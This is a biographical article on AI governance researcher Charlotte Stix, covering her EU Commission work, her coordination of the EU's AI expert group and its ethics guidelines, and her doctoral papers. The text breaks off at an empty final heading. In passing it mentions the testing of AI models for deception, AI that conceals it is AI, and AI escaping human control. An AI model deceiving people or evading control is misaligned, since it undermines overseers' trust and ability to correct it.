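# Charlotte Stix: from EU AI policy to head of AI governance at Apollo Research

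## Philosophy, the European Commission and Cambridge: the years to 2020

Charlotte Stix is an AI policy researcher and the Chief Governance Officer of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for deception and advises governments on the risk of losing control of them. The World Economic Forum's page on her still lists her earlier Apollo title, Head of AI Governance. Since about 2017 she has worked in AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, company rules and norms that steer how people develop and use AI.

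Most of the public record of Stix's early career consists of short biographies on the websites of employers and event hosts, who usually publish what a speaker sends them. The biographies are consistent about where she worked and roughly when, but they give different job titles, and their praise is hard to trace to any source other than Stix herself.

### Philosophy, a magazine and future generations

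Stix studied philosophy at University College London from 2009 to 2012, then took a master's in cognitive sciences and philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2012–2013. The fullest set of dates, including these, comes from a CV on the website of the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in the Austrian Alps. Her profile at the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge body that brings researchers and policymakers together, also lists degrees in fashion design and the performing arts but gives no dates or institutions for them.

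From 2012 to 2015 she was editor-in-chief of *Quill Magazine* in London. According to the Cambridge profile, she founded an "award winning culture magazine" and ran it with a team of 15 freelancers. This was probably *Quill*, though the profile names neither the magazine nor the award.

Stix took her first policy job in 2016 at the World Future Council, a foundation that promotes laws in the interest of people not yet born. Because these people cannot vote or go to court, the council and its allies want present-day institutions to act for them. Wales, for instance, created a Future Generations Commissioner by law in 2015. Stix was Policy Officer for Emerging Technologies and Future Generations until 2017, and the speaker biography in Knowledge4Innovation's *Charlotte Stix* describes the work as advocacy for future generations' rights. Her later work at Cambridge again combined technology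 with a concern for the long term. The Alpbach CV also lists her as a co-founder of The Consciousness Lab in London in 2017, but does not describe it.

### Programme officer at the European Commission

In 2017 Stix moved to Luxembourg to work for the European Commission, the EU's executive, in the robotics and AI unit of its digital department, DG CONNECT. The Commission's paperwork lists her title as Programme Officer, but some later biographies give it as Policy Officer, which suggests rather different work.

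A programme officer at the Commission oversees research grants. The Commission distributes much of its research budget through open competitions, which in those years ran under a programme called Horizon 2020. Groups of universities, institutes and companies bid together for a grant, and outside experts score the bids. A Commission officer then settles the grant agreement with the winning group, reads its reports, calls in reviewers to check its progress and approves the payments. The officer can delay payments if the research goes off course.

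Stix oversaw €18 million of projects in this way, according to the Centre for Science and Policy. *Charlotte Stix*, a 2021 biography published by Germany's computer science society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, says she "led over 18 million in robotics and AI projects". "Oversaw" is probably more accurate, given what the job involves. Neither biography names the projects. Robotics grants under Horizon 2020 were typically a few million euros each, so the sum would fit perhaps half a dozen projects.

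According to the Cambridge profile, she also contributed to the EU's AI strategy as the unit's "youngest ever team member", a description found only in supplied biographies. The strategy is presumably *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which the Commission issued in April 2018. Nobody has documented how much she contributed to it, but her name appears on a workshop report from the same months.

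### The 2018 survey of European AI

*The European AI Landscape* (Stix, 2018) reports on a workshop that the Commission held in Brussels in January 2018 with EurAI, the federation of Europe's national AI societies. It describes what universities, companies and governments were doing in AI in each of 20 countries, and speakers from 18 of them gave presentations at the workshop. The report covers 17 of the EU's then 28 members, plus Israel, Norway and Switzerland. Poland, Greece and Hungary were among the EU members it did not cover.

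The result is uneven, as such exercises tend to be. Austria reported 17 research institutes, 13 robotics companies and an estimated 7,900 industrial robots. Belgium supplied grant statistics instead: between 2011 and 2017 its French-speaking research fund accepted 67 of 241 AI-related applications, and its Flemish one 175 of 832. Estonia had set out to write traffic law for self-driving cars and concluded that it would do better to work on liability and accountability for AI in general. These are different kinds of fact, and nobody could rank countries by them. Stix called the report an "initial snapshot" and a scoping document, and a disclaimer on the cover notes that no national authority had reviewed it and that it does not represent the Commission's views. (Its list of the EU's top ten start-up cities has nine names on it.)

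All the speakers wanted a single EU approach to AI, arguing that no European country could compete alone. Most worried about academics and students leaving for the United States and China, and most thought limited access to open data was slowing development. Funding was growing from a low base. European AI start-ups raised €3.6 billion in 2017, almost three times the 2016 figure.

After the presentations, Barry O'Sullivan, an AI professor at University College Cork, led a discussion of what was holding Europe back. It took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Much of the discussion was about talent. Participants thought that industry salaries and a conservative home market drew young researchers away, and that bureaucracy made matters worse. One informal comparison was that setting up a company took a couple of days in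 Silicon Valley and up to six months in France. Participants also feared that each country would write its own strategy and duplicate its neighbours' work.

Ten proposals came out of the day. The most ambitious was a European research centre for AI modelled on CERN, the shared physics laboratory near Geneva. Others included a data infrastructure open to researchers across borders, and more funding for research on current and future AI systems and their large-scale effects, "such as safety".

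Safety was otherwise a minor theme. Several countries complained that talk of killer robots and other dystopias was getting in the way of beneficial AI. One country acknowledged that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity, but considered this less relevant to near-term developments. Stix, who now advises governments on this kind of risk, gave it one line in her list of a dozen takeaways in early 2018. The attendance list includes Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and Oxford who published a research agenda for AI governance later that year.

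### Cambridge and the question of European leadership

Stix left the Commission in 2018 for the University of Cambridge, where she became Research Associate and AI Policy Officer at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre opened in 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. Its philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists study the nature of machine intelligence and its effects on society, including effects that may be decades away.

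Her project, AI Policy and Responsible Innovation, dealt with how technologists, policymakers and others might work together on AI. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, it looked at the role and prospects of regulation, and at how industry leaders could balance near-term commercial duties against broader, longer-term challenges. Balancing near-term and long-term concerns is an old difficulty in the field. People who work on present harms, such as biased software, compete for attention and money with people who work on the dangers of much more capable systems, and the two groups often distrust each other's priorities. Stix was planning a paper on this difficulty with the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, under the working title "Connecting Short-Term with Long-Term Policy-Making for Artificial Intelligence".

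Her main publication from the Cambridge post addressed the problem that the Brussels workshop had left open. Her Alpbach CV lists it as forthcoming under the title "Why doesn't Europe lead on Artificial Intelligence?" It came out in March 2019 as *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2020); the later year is that of the copy she posted to an open repository on 28 December 2020. The new title suits the contents better, because Stix did not assume that the EU was behind. She asked why people rarely count it among the leading powers, whether that reputation is accurate, and what the EU would have to do to take a larger role.

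Her survey drew mainly on EU legislation, strategy papers, funding decisions and public databases of projects, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page for the report (2019). The 2018 workshop report had relied largely on national speakers, who each had an interest in presenting their country well. The survey's sources were more reliable on what the EU's institutions had decided and paid for, but weaker on what companies were doing, since a database of public grants does not record product launches or researchers' resignations.

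The survey's starkest figures are for venture capital investment, which in 2016 came to €6.5 billion in the EU and €39.4 billion in the United States, about six times as much. A young company that needs a large sum quickly is therefore more likely to find it in America, and may move there or sell itself to an American buyer. Stix also reported €1.5 billion of EU research funding for AI, which the Commission had planned for 2018 to 2020. That sum is not directly comparable with the venture capital, because it covered three years and consisted of public grants, which pay for research rather than for turning a start-up into a large firm.

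The survey also treats the brain drain as a cause of Europe's weak position. The two problems reinforce each other, because researchers go where well-funded companies are hiring and investors prefer places with many researchers. More university funding alone does not break this cycle, because Europe may just train people for American employers. The workshop had similarly found that Europe had a very strong academic base but a poor record of keeping the people it trained.

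According to Stix, the EU stood out for its aim of "ethical AI", meaning AI whose development respects people's rights and earns their trust. It is debatable whether this aim offers a route to leadership. The argument in favour is that companies must meet European rules to sell to hundreds of millions of Europeans, and may find it cheaper to meet them everywhere, as many did after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in May 2018. The argument against is that a reputation for ethics does not attract venture capital or keep engineers in Paris or Berlin, and has little influence on foreign developers unless someone turns the principles into requirements. Stix went on to work on turning principles into requirements, first as coordinator of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), the independent group the Commission had set up in June 2018, and then in a doctorate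 at Eindhoven University of Technology. She remained connected to the Leverhulme Centre as a fellow.

Alongside the Cambridge post she advised Element AI, a Montreal start-up that built AI software for businesses. The Alpbach CV dates this role from 2018 and gives her title as Policy Advisor; other biographies describe the work as advice on European AI policy or on the company's European engagement. She was therefore studying EU policy at a university while advising a company on it. Such dual roles are common in the field, and the survey discloses hers by listing her as an advisor to the company. By 2021 the biographies described the role in the past tense. Element AI had by then agreed to sell itself to the American software company ServiceNow, the kind of sale that Europeans feared for their own start-ups.

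### The EuropeanAI newsletter

By her Cambridge years Stix was also running the EuropeanAI newsletter, a digest of AI policy in the EU. No reliable source gives the date of its first issue. A Knowledge4Innovation biography, written when she was a doctoral researcher, describes it as "bi-monthly", which can mean twice a month or every two months, with over 1,900 subscribers. The biography also calls the newsletter "widely seen as the definitive resource" on its subject. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, uses the same phrase in its profile of her, so both were repeating supplied praise rather than making independent judgements.

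The Adriatic Aerospace Association (A3Space) reposted one issue in full on 17 September 2022 as *The EuropeanAI Newsletter* (2022). It opens with brief notices, including one on the European Parliament's debate over regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings where companies can test AI systems. Two longer items follow.

The first concerns the EU's planned regulation on foreign subsidies, whose connection to AI is not obvious. Stix begins by explaining how it works. A company planning a merger in the EU, or bidding for a public contract there, must notify the Commission if the deal is above a certain size. The Commission then checks whether money from a non-EU government is distorting competition, and can approve the deal or demand remedies. In a passage headed "Why is it AI-relevant?", Stix notes that the United States held about 30 per cent of the stock of foreign direct investment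 in the EU in 2020, so American companies were the most exposed to the new rules. The US and the EU were also both subsidising factories for computer chips, on which AI depends, while promising each other to avoid a subsidy race. Stix saw the regulation as a fallback for the EU in case other countries' industrial policy changed unexpectedly.

The second, shorter item covers a study for the European Parliament on how to audit the datasets used in automated decisions. Stix picked out two of its policy options as the most interesting: applying existing and proposed laws to bias instead of writing new ones, and certifying datasets.

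The issue is written for readers who follow Brussels closely and want to know why a trade law might matter to a chip factory. Dessislava Fessenko provided research and editorial support, and it carries a disclaimer that the contents are personal opinion only. The newsletter was evidently still running in 2022, but it is unclear whether it still appears.

### Awards and fellowships

Her best-known distinction is a place on Forbes magazine's 30 Under 30 list for Europe. The date, 2020, comes from her Knowledge4Innovation biography, not from Forbes.

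The Gesellschaft für Informatik's biography has the longest list of her other honours and roles, but gives no years. According to it, the St. Gallen Symposium, a student-run conference in Switzerland, named her a Leader of Tomorrow, and the World Economic Forum named her a "Young Global Shaper". The second title seems to combine the names of two Forum networks, the Global Shapers, for people in their twenties, and the Young Global Leaders, for those somewhat older. She was more likely a Global Shaper. She was also a fellow of the Forum's AI Council and served on its Global Future Council on Neurotechnologies, which dealt with devices that read or influence the brain. The biographies differ on whether she was a "fellow" or an "expert" there, and the Forum's own short profile of her lists none of these roles.

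## Coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI

Stix next became coordinator of the AI HLEG, after much of its work was done. The lawyer Nathalie Smuha had been coordinator when the group wrote its best-known text, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of April 2019. Stix was coordinator in July 2020, when the group finished its last major text, a self-assessment checklist known as ALTAI.

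### Why the Commission wanted an expert group

The Commission advertised for members in March 2018, a few weeks before it issued its AI strategy. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* argued that AI would help in fields such as farming and health care, but that it also raised "legitimate concerns" which the EU should address if it wanted people to trust the technology. The group would recommend policy for the medium and long term, help run a wider public forum, and propose ethics guidelines on matters such as fairness, safety, privacy and the future of work.

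Many sets of ethics principles for AI already existed. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) lists efforts by Denmark, Finland, Britain, Germany, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Dubai, as well as by international bodies and private initiatives. A company selling across the EU could hardly tell which to follow. The Commission wanted a single European set practical enough for engineers to use.

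The Commission planned for up to 30 members. Nearly 500 people and organisations applied, and in June 2018 it appointed 52, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). They came from 28 countries, and 44 per cent were women. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member and became the group's best-known critic. In slides for a talk at the European Parliament, he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (Metzinger, 2019).

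Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, chaired the group. Members were reimbursed for travel but not paid. One working group, under Nozha Boujemaa, drafted the ethics guidelines. Another, under Barry O'Sullivan, drafted policy recommendations. O'Sullivan had led the discussion at the Brussels workshop that Stix wrote up in 2018.

The group produced four documents in two years. It published the Ethics Guidelines first, then 33 policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and governments in June 2019. The European Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year. In July 2020 the group finished with ALTAI and a paper on how the recommendations might work in the public sector, health care, and manufacturing and connected devices.

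### What the coordinator did, and when

The 52 members debated, wrote and adopted the texts, so the credit or blame for the content belongs mainly to them. The coordinator was not a member and had no vote. According to Smuha's byline, the post was in DG CONNECT, the department where Stix had overseen research grants. Under the call for members, the Commission provided the group's secretariat and had to publish the group's agendas, minutes and submissions. The coordinator's job has no public description, but it presumably consisted of preparing meetings, gathering comments and edits, and dealing with outsiders on the group's behalf. ALTAI lists Stix as its contact, with the title of AI HLEG coordinator.

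No source gives the dates of Stix's term, but she probably started in the second half of 2019, and she was still in the post in July 2020, when the group's mandate ended. Smuha wrote of her own time as coordinator in the past tense in an article for the August 2019 issue of a law journal. In the slides of a 2019 talk in Vienna, Stix (2020) described herself as a Cambridge researcher and an adviser to Element AI. The biographies that Knowledge4Innovation and the Gesellschaft für Informatik published during her doctorate say she was "most recently" the group's coordinator.

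Some accounts say instead that she coordinated the European AI Alliance, the Commission's open online forum on AI. The Commission launched the Alliance on the day it announced the expert group, and the forum drew more than 4,000 members. The two bodies were close enough to confuse. The call for members gave the expert group the job of steering the Alliance, and EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the group's entry in the Commission's register, repeats this. But a later page, the European Commission's *The European AI Alliance*, says the Alliance was created to steer the group.

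Alliance members sent in comments and the expert group used them. Whoever coordinated the group would have dealt with the Alliance regularly, which may be how the second title arose. But the Commission's page on the Alliance lists no coordinator, and the only well-documented title is coordinator of the AI HLEG.

### From the draft to the Guidelines

The group had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it, while also working on its policy recommendations. Many people, including some members, criticised this timetable.

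The draft appeared on 18 December 2018. The Commission then opened a six-week public consultation through the Alliance, and more than 500 commenters responded. Representatives of the EU's member states gave their views at a meeting in January. The comments led to several changes. Some readers thought the draft blurred ethics and law, so that a company might treat following the guidelines as a substitute for obeying the law. A small legal task force revised the document to remove that impression, and the final version lists being lawful, ethical and robust as separate requirements for trustworthy AI. Others asked what to do when two principles conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs.

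On other points, the commenters disagreed as sharply as the members did. The worst dispute was over whether to list artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) as a risk. The members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting before adoption.

The expert group adopted the Guidelines by consensus after nine in-person meetings and published them on 8 April 2019. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but none did. Still, the group noted on the first page that not every member agreed with every statement.

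The text moves from the abstract to the concrete. It begins with four principles drawn from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these it derives seven requirements for AI systems:

1. **Human agency and oversight**, including respect for fundamental rights.
2. **Technical robustness and safety**, including resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy and reliability.
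3. **Privacy and data governance**, including the quality of data and who has access to it.
4. **Transparency**, so that people can trace and explain what a system does and know what they are dealing with.
5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness**, including the avoidance of unfair bias and design that disabled people can use.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being**, including effects on democracy.
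7. **Accountability**, including audits, the reporting of harm, and redress.

A third chapter turns each requirement into questions for the people who build or use a system. The members had wanted to test these questions on a few real cases before publishing them but ran out of time, so they published the list as a trial version and tested it afterwards.

### The pilot and ALTAI

The trial began in June 2019 and is the part of the process in which Stix was most likely involved. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, describes three ways of collecting feedback: 50 day-long interviews with selected companies, separate surveys for technical and non-technical respondents, and a dedicated space on the Alliance. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) reports over 350 participants.

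Their complaints were mostly about usability. According to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the revision shortened the list, removed overlapping questions and cut ambiguous adjectives. It also let users skip questions that did not apply and distinguished legal duties from advice more clearly. The group presented the result on 17 July 2020, as a document and as a prototype web tool.

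The first requirement shows how the checklist works. The Guidelines divide it into fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. ALTAI's questions on human oversight cover whether a person can step in at each decision or only monitors the system as it runs, whether the overseers have had specific training, and whether there is a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. Answering these questions can lead developers to discover that their product has no stop button, even though hardly any would say they oppose human autonomy.

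ALTAI has more than a hundred such questions, and no single employee can probably answer them all. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *How to complete ALTAI* suggests involving data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-end staff who will work with the system. The web tool then draws a chart of how well the system meets each of the seven requirements and makes recommendations. The chart is based entirely on the organisation's own answers, which nobody checks, so it is very weak evidence for a customer or a regulator. It can help a company that wants to find its weak points, and according to the instructions its sole purpose is to show where to improve.

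### The missing red lines

The group drew its sharpest criticism for removing "red lines" from the Guidelines. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining these lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The journalists Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the two held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. Industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

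Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives when they included trade associations, exactly half the group, and four experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, told them that industry dominated the group too much and that it had no academic expert on data protection. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them on this. She called the Guidelines a breakthrough and praised the group's diversity in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement released the day the Guidelines were published.

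Metzinger used the term "ethics washing" for organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He made his case in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted in part as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy, and described the expert group's guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He wrote that the guidelines were "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best document of their kind in the world. He was still critical in July 2021, when he said in *Geist aus der Flasche*, an interview with the German academic magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, that business representatives above all had stifled more serious ethical approaches.

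The evidence supports him fairly well on the red lines. Smuha is right that under consensus no camp could impose its views on the others, but consensus also favoured deletion, because supporters of a ban needed everyone's agreement to keep it and an opponent had only to withhold theirs. In a vote, the 26 would have been one short of a majority. The subjects themselves largely survived. The Guidelines still list covert AI, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as "critical concerns", and say that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on a system "should not proceed in that form". However, this leaves developers to judge when no such trade-off exists, a discretion that a red line would have removed.

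Industry influence explains less about how the group treated long-term risks. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on the possibility that AI might one day escape human control or become conscious, but it was reduced to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, the members who threatened to resign over the section were two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Smuha also recalls that opinion on artificial general intelligence often did not divide by type of member.

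The charge that the exercise served to put off legislation is harder to settle. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of finishing the Guidelines late, so there was some delay. But the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to write anything else. The group was probably not trying to avoid regulation, since its second document, only a few months later, urged the EU to consider binding rules on the critical concerns, along with compulsory audits and advance oversight for AI systems that significantly affect people's lives.

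The members' discontent continued after the Guidelines. In spring 2020, when Stix was probably already coordinator, two of the group's ethicists wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts in its new AI policy paper.

### Stix's reply

Stix answered the critics in the 2021 paper, which she wrote at Eindhoven after the group had disbanded. She concedes that the balance between industry and civil society members could have been better, and acknowledges the concern that the group had too few ethicists. An open call reaches those who have the time and confidence to apply, so she proposes that the Commission also hand-pick organisations such as the European Network Against Racism. She thinks the people an AI system is most likely to harm should have an "outsized say" on it.

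Stix defends the way the group worked. Most bodies that write AI principles consult the public before they start, if they consult at all. The AI HLEG asked for comments on a draft and again after publication, and rewrote its checklist as a result. She treats this as a method other governments could copy, and she built a framework on it in her doctoral research. She was partly praising her own work, although the first of these consultations took place under Smuha.

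Her reply to the charge of ethics washing is weaker. She notes that critics mostly aim it at companies that write principles to fend off regulation, whereas she is writing about how governments can give principles more influence on policy. But Metzinger was criticising a group that a government had convened, and he had told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, too, sometimes use ethics as a substitute for regulation. Stix cites him on the red lines without saying whether he was right, and states that she makes no assumption about the merits of the criticism as a whole. Her reticence is understandable, because she had recently worked for all 52 members. But it leaves open whether a better process would have kept the red lines in, since the public consultation she admires took place before the final text appeared without them.

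## Doctoral research at Eindhoven: turning ethics principles into policy

Stix earned her doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, in the philosophy and ethics group of the Department of Industrial Engineering and Innovation Sciences. Her 222-page thesis, *Towards Safe, Ethical and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence in the European Union and Beyond*, is dated 20 April 2023. The university's *Supervised Work* lists it among the theses that the philosopher Vincent C. Müller supervised.

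Stix was a student of Vincent C. Müller from 2019 to 2023, according to his Eindhoven University of Technology staff page. She had a Luxembourg PhD fellowship, and her project was called "Ethical Theory for AI Policy". The page lists no second supervisor. Müller wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s article on the ethics of AI and robotics.

Her doctorate overlapped with her work for the AI HLEG. Her papers from these years deal with how governments come to act on ethical advice after a group like this has finished, and what institutions they need to do so.

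### Actionable Principles

By 2021 companies, governments and international bodies had published many sets of AI ethics principles, but Stix could find few clear changes in government policy that could be traced to them. A law that cited a particular passage would count, as would a programme that carried out a recommendation. She considered that it might be too early to judge the principles, since most were less than two years old, or that they might be no use to governments in their existing form. She pursued the second possibility and proposed "Actionable Principles", AI ethics principles developed so that governments can turn them into policy.

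Stix was willing to accept "workable pragmatic outcomes" that a strict ethicist would find inadequate. She thought a principle could lead to a law, but could also influence research funding, taxes, school programmes or the design of pensions in an automated economy. Her framework has three parts, which she calls pathways: a landscape assessment, broad participation, and tools for carrying out the recommendations.

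A landscape assessment is a study that drafters make before they write anything. It covers what the technology can do and how fast it may spread, what the public and policymakers understand about it, and which laws already apply. Stix illustrates it with the principle that AI "should not unduly influence human agency", which is too broad for an official to act on. If drafters first studied synthetic media (sound and images generated by AI), they might find that no technical tool detects all of it, that the public knows little about it, and that a Californian law requires online bots to identify themselves but does not cover everything an AI system produces. They would then know that the gap concerned fake recordings more than chatbots. A duty to label such recordings is an obvious candidate for a better principle, though Stix does not write one herself. The EU's AI Act later included such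 a duty.

Her example of a missing assessment comes from New York City, where a 2017 bill created a task force to review the city's use of automated decision systems, including cases where they had harmed people. Critics found the task force's final recommendations weak. Stix attributes this partly to a lack of resources for studying the systems in use. She also cites the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, which argued that any such body needs the power to obtain the information its work requires. The example supports AI Now's point better than Stix's, because task force members had complained publicly that the city would not tell them which systems it was using. Better planning would not have helped them much without the power to obtain that information.

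### Consultation and tools

Stix's second pathway is participation. She wants drafters to consult outsiders before, during and after the writing. When a committee consults only beforehand, as a House of Lords committee did for its 2018 report on AI, contributors have to guess what will be useful and the committee has to guess what to ask, so both the questions and the answers are vague. Consulting on a draft gives people something specific to criticize, and consulting after publication can show why people aren't following the advice or which assumptions are out of date.

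She also expects wide consultation to expose words that people use in different senses. In one survey she cites, more than 81 per cent of AI principles documents recommended safety and security in some form, but people disagree about what counts as safe enough. Computer scientists use legal terms about fairness without always knowing their legal meaning. A group can agree on such a word while drafting and discover only when someone has to apply it that they understood it differently.

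This is true, but consulting more people does not reliably make principles less vague. The AI HLEG consulted widely, and Metzinger still called the result deliberately vague. A consultation can reveal that people mean different things by "fairness", but somebody then has to choose one meaning and disappoint the rest, which is hard for a body that works by consensus.

Experts on EU policy do not seem to give participation much priority either. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of expert opinion on the future of European AI governance, citizen participation scored lowest in a list of priorities, although several respondents praised it in their written answers. One of them thought it was more important to define the mechanisms that participation would feed into.

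The third pathway is closer to that respondent's concern. Stix wants principles to come with tools and an indication of who should use them. Some tools are technical, such as methods for explaining a system's output, red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults) and repeated testing after release. Others are organisational, such as impact assessments like the Canadian government's, records that let outsiders audit a system, and safe ways for employees to report concerns. Funding can also be a tool. A principle about protecting the environment is more likely to have an effect if it comes with a recommendation to fund research on algorithms that need less computing power.

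### A single case, studied from inside

The framework rests mainly on the AI HLEG's Ethics Guidelines, which Stix chose partly because they had influenced EU policy. Choosing a successful case makes it hard to tell which features of the process made it succeed. A simpler explanation for the Guidelines' influence is that the Commission, which proposes EU legislation, set up the expert group, so the group was writing for the people who would draft the law. Official backing is not enough on its own, since the New York task force also had it and achieved little, but it probably helped the Guidelines more than a second round of consultation did.

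The case also supports only part of the framework. Stix draws the mixed membership, repeated consultations and toolboxes from the AI HLEG. The landscape assessment is her own addition, which she supports with New York and hypothetical cases as examples.

She says explicitly that her paper covers how people should develop principles, not what the principles should say. This keeps the paper manageable, but a bad set of principles could pass every test in it, and governments would then adopt them more easily. The AI HLEG could not have used her framework to decide whether to keep its red lines.

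The main text of *Actionable Principles* does not mention that Stix had coordinated the group whose methods she was recommending. This does not show that she concealed her role, since authors often put such declarations in a footnote or at the end of an article. She disclosed it in the first footnote of another paper from the same period, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), which states that she was the group's coordinator during the writing and used no information from that work.

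### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

*Bridging the Gap* is evidently the paper Stix had planned with Matthijs Maas at Cambridge. It is about the division between researchers concerned with AI's near-term harms and those concerned with its long-term dangers. Stix and Maas think people exaggerate this division, and they propose that the two camps work together despite their differences, using an idea from constitutional law.

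An incompletely theorized agreement is an agreement about what to do among people who disagree about why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s, partly to explain how judges with different theories of law can reach the same ruling. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

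They apply the idea to four areas of AI policy. One is the publication of research that others could misuse. Some researchers may want more caution because criminals could exploit a new language model next year, and others because openly publishing ever more advanced systems could eventually be catastrophic, but both groups can support the same review before publication. Another is the protection of people's autonomy from surveillance and manipulation. Those who study present harms object to companies and governments steering people's behaviour now, while those who think about the distant future fear that some generation could use such tools to make its own values permanent. The other two are military AI, where the camps were already working together, and disinformation.

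The argument for uniting is that policymakers may treat a divided field as a set of interest groups and ignore all of them. Stix and Maas support it with three episodes from the history of technology:

- In 2003 the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley had a public quarrel that reduced their field to a caricature, and the field lost a chance to influence policy on its responsible development.
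- In 1975 biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms.
- In the 1950s and 1960s scientists opposed to anti-ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals, cultivated officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the treaty of 1972 that limited such missiles.

Three chosen episodes cannot establish a rule, and the authors claim only that some of these dynamics may carry over to AI.

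They acknowledge that their proposal has limits. Because the parties never examine their differences, none of them knows when the agreement will break down, and a change in the technology could end it suddenly. Agreeing early on one policy may also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer another. The proposal assumes that AI policy is urgent and that the theoretical disputes are intractable, and a reader may reject either assumption. Finally, a careless agreement may repeat the problem that *Actionable Principles* set out to solve, by settling on a phrase like "responsible AI development" instead of a definite policy such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. The parties would then have stopped arguing about their principles and gained nothing in return.

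Events in March 2023 gave some support to the diagnosis and less to the remedy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for their work on the present harms of language models, replied within days. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for AI-generated content, but objected that its focus on hypothetical dangers distracted from people whom AI was already harming. The two sides had common ground on policy, as Stix and Maas had predicted, but this did not unite them, because they still disagreed about which problem deserved the public's attention.

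### A third way, and the institutions to run it

In her chapter *The ghost of AI governance past, present and future*, Stix (2022) treats the EU as a third force in a field that people usually describe as a race between the United States and China. She traces EU policy from the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics to the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, and presents it as a coherent series of measures built around trustworthy AI. She also covers "digital sovereignty", Europe's ability to run its digital economy without depending on foreign suppliers, and looks ahead to AI megaprojects, EU agencies for AI, and technical standards. The chapter appeared in print in Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *The Oxford handbook of AI governance* (2024).

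Sovereignty has since become more pressing. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* describes European fears that American politics could suddenly cut Europe off from the AI technology it relies on.

The megaprojects have made some progress. In *Forge Ahead or Fall Behind*, Balland and Renda (2023) called for a joint European effort on AI, citing earlier successes such as Airbus and the Ariane rocket. Participants at a Brussels roundtable were still discussing a large-scale initiative in June 2024, and their discussion fed into Renda's (2024) paper *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, and its president compared the plan to CERN. Participants in the 2018 workshop that Stix wrote up had also called for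 a CERN for AI, but they had in mind a research centre, of which a computing centre is only a part.

She had made a more definite forecast about agencies in *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021), where she thought it "not unlikely" that the EU would have a European AI Agency within ten years. She described four roles it might take: coordinating the work of others, analysing, developing, and investigating. Each has drawbacks. For example, a coordinator that involved all 27 member states would be inclusive, but slow in an emergency and easily overstretched. She urged people to think about the design early, because institutions are hard to change once they exist and later governments tend to use whatever is already there.

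The EU has not created an independent agency so far, though Stix's forecast runs until 2031. In 2024 it set up an AI Office inside DG CONNECT, her old department, to supervise developers of general-purpose AI models, among other tasks. A separate board of member states handles coordination. Her emphasis on institutions has held up well. One expert in *Governing rapid technological change* thought that the Act's rules for general-purpose AI would depend more on how European institutions perform than on the text of the law.

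### The seven requirements in the AI Act

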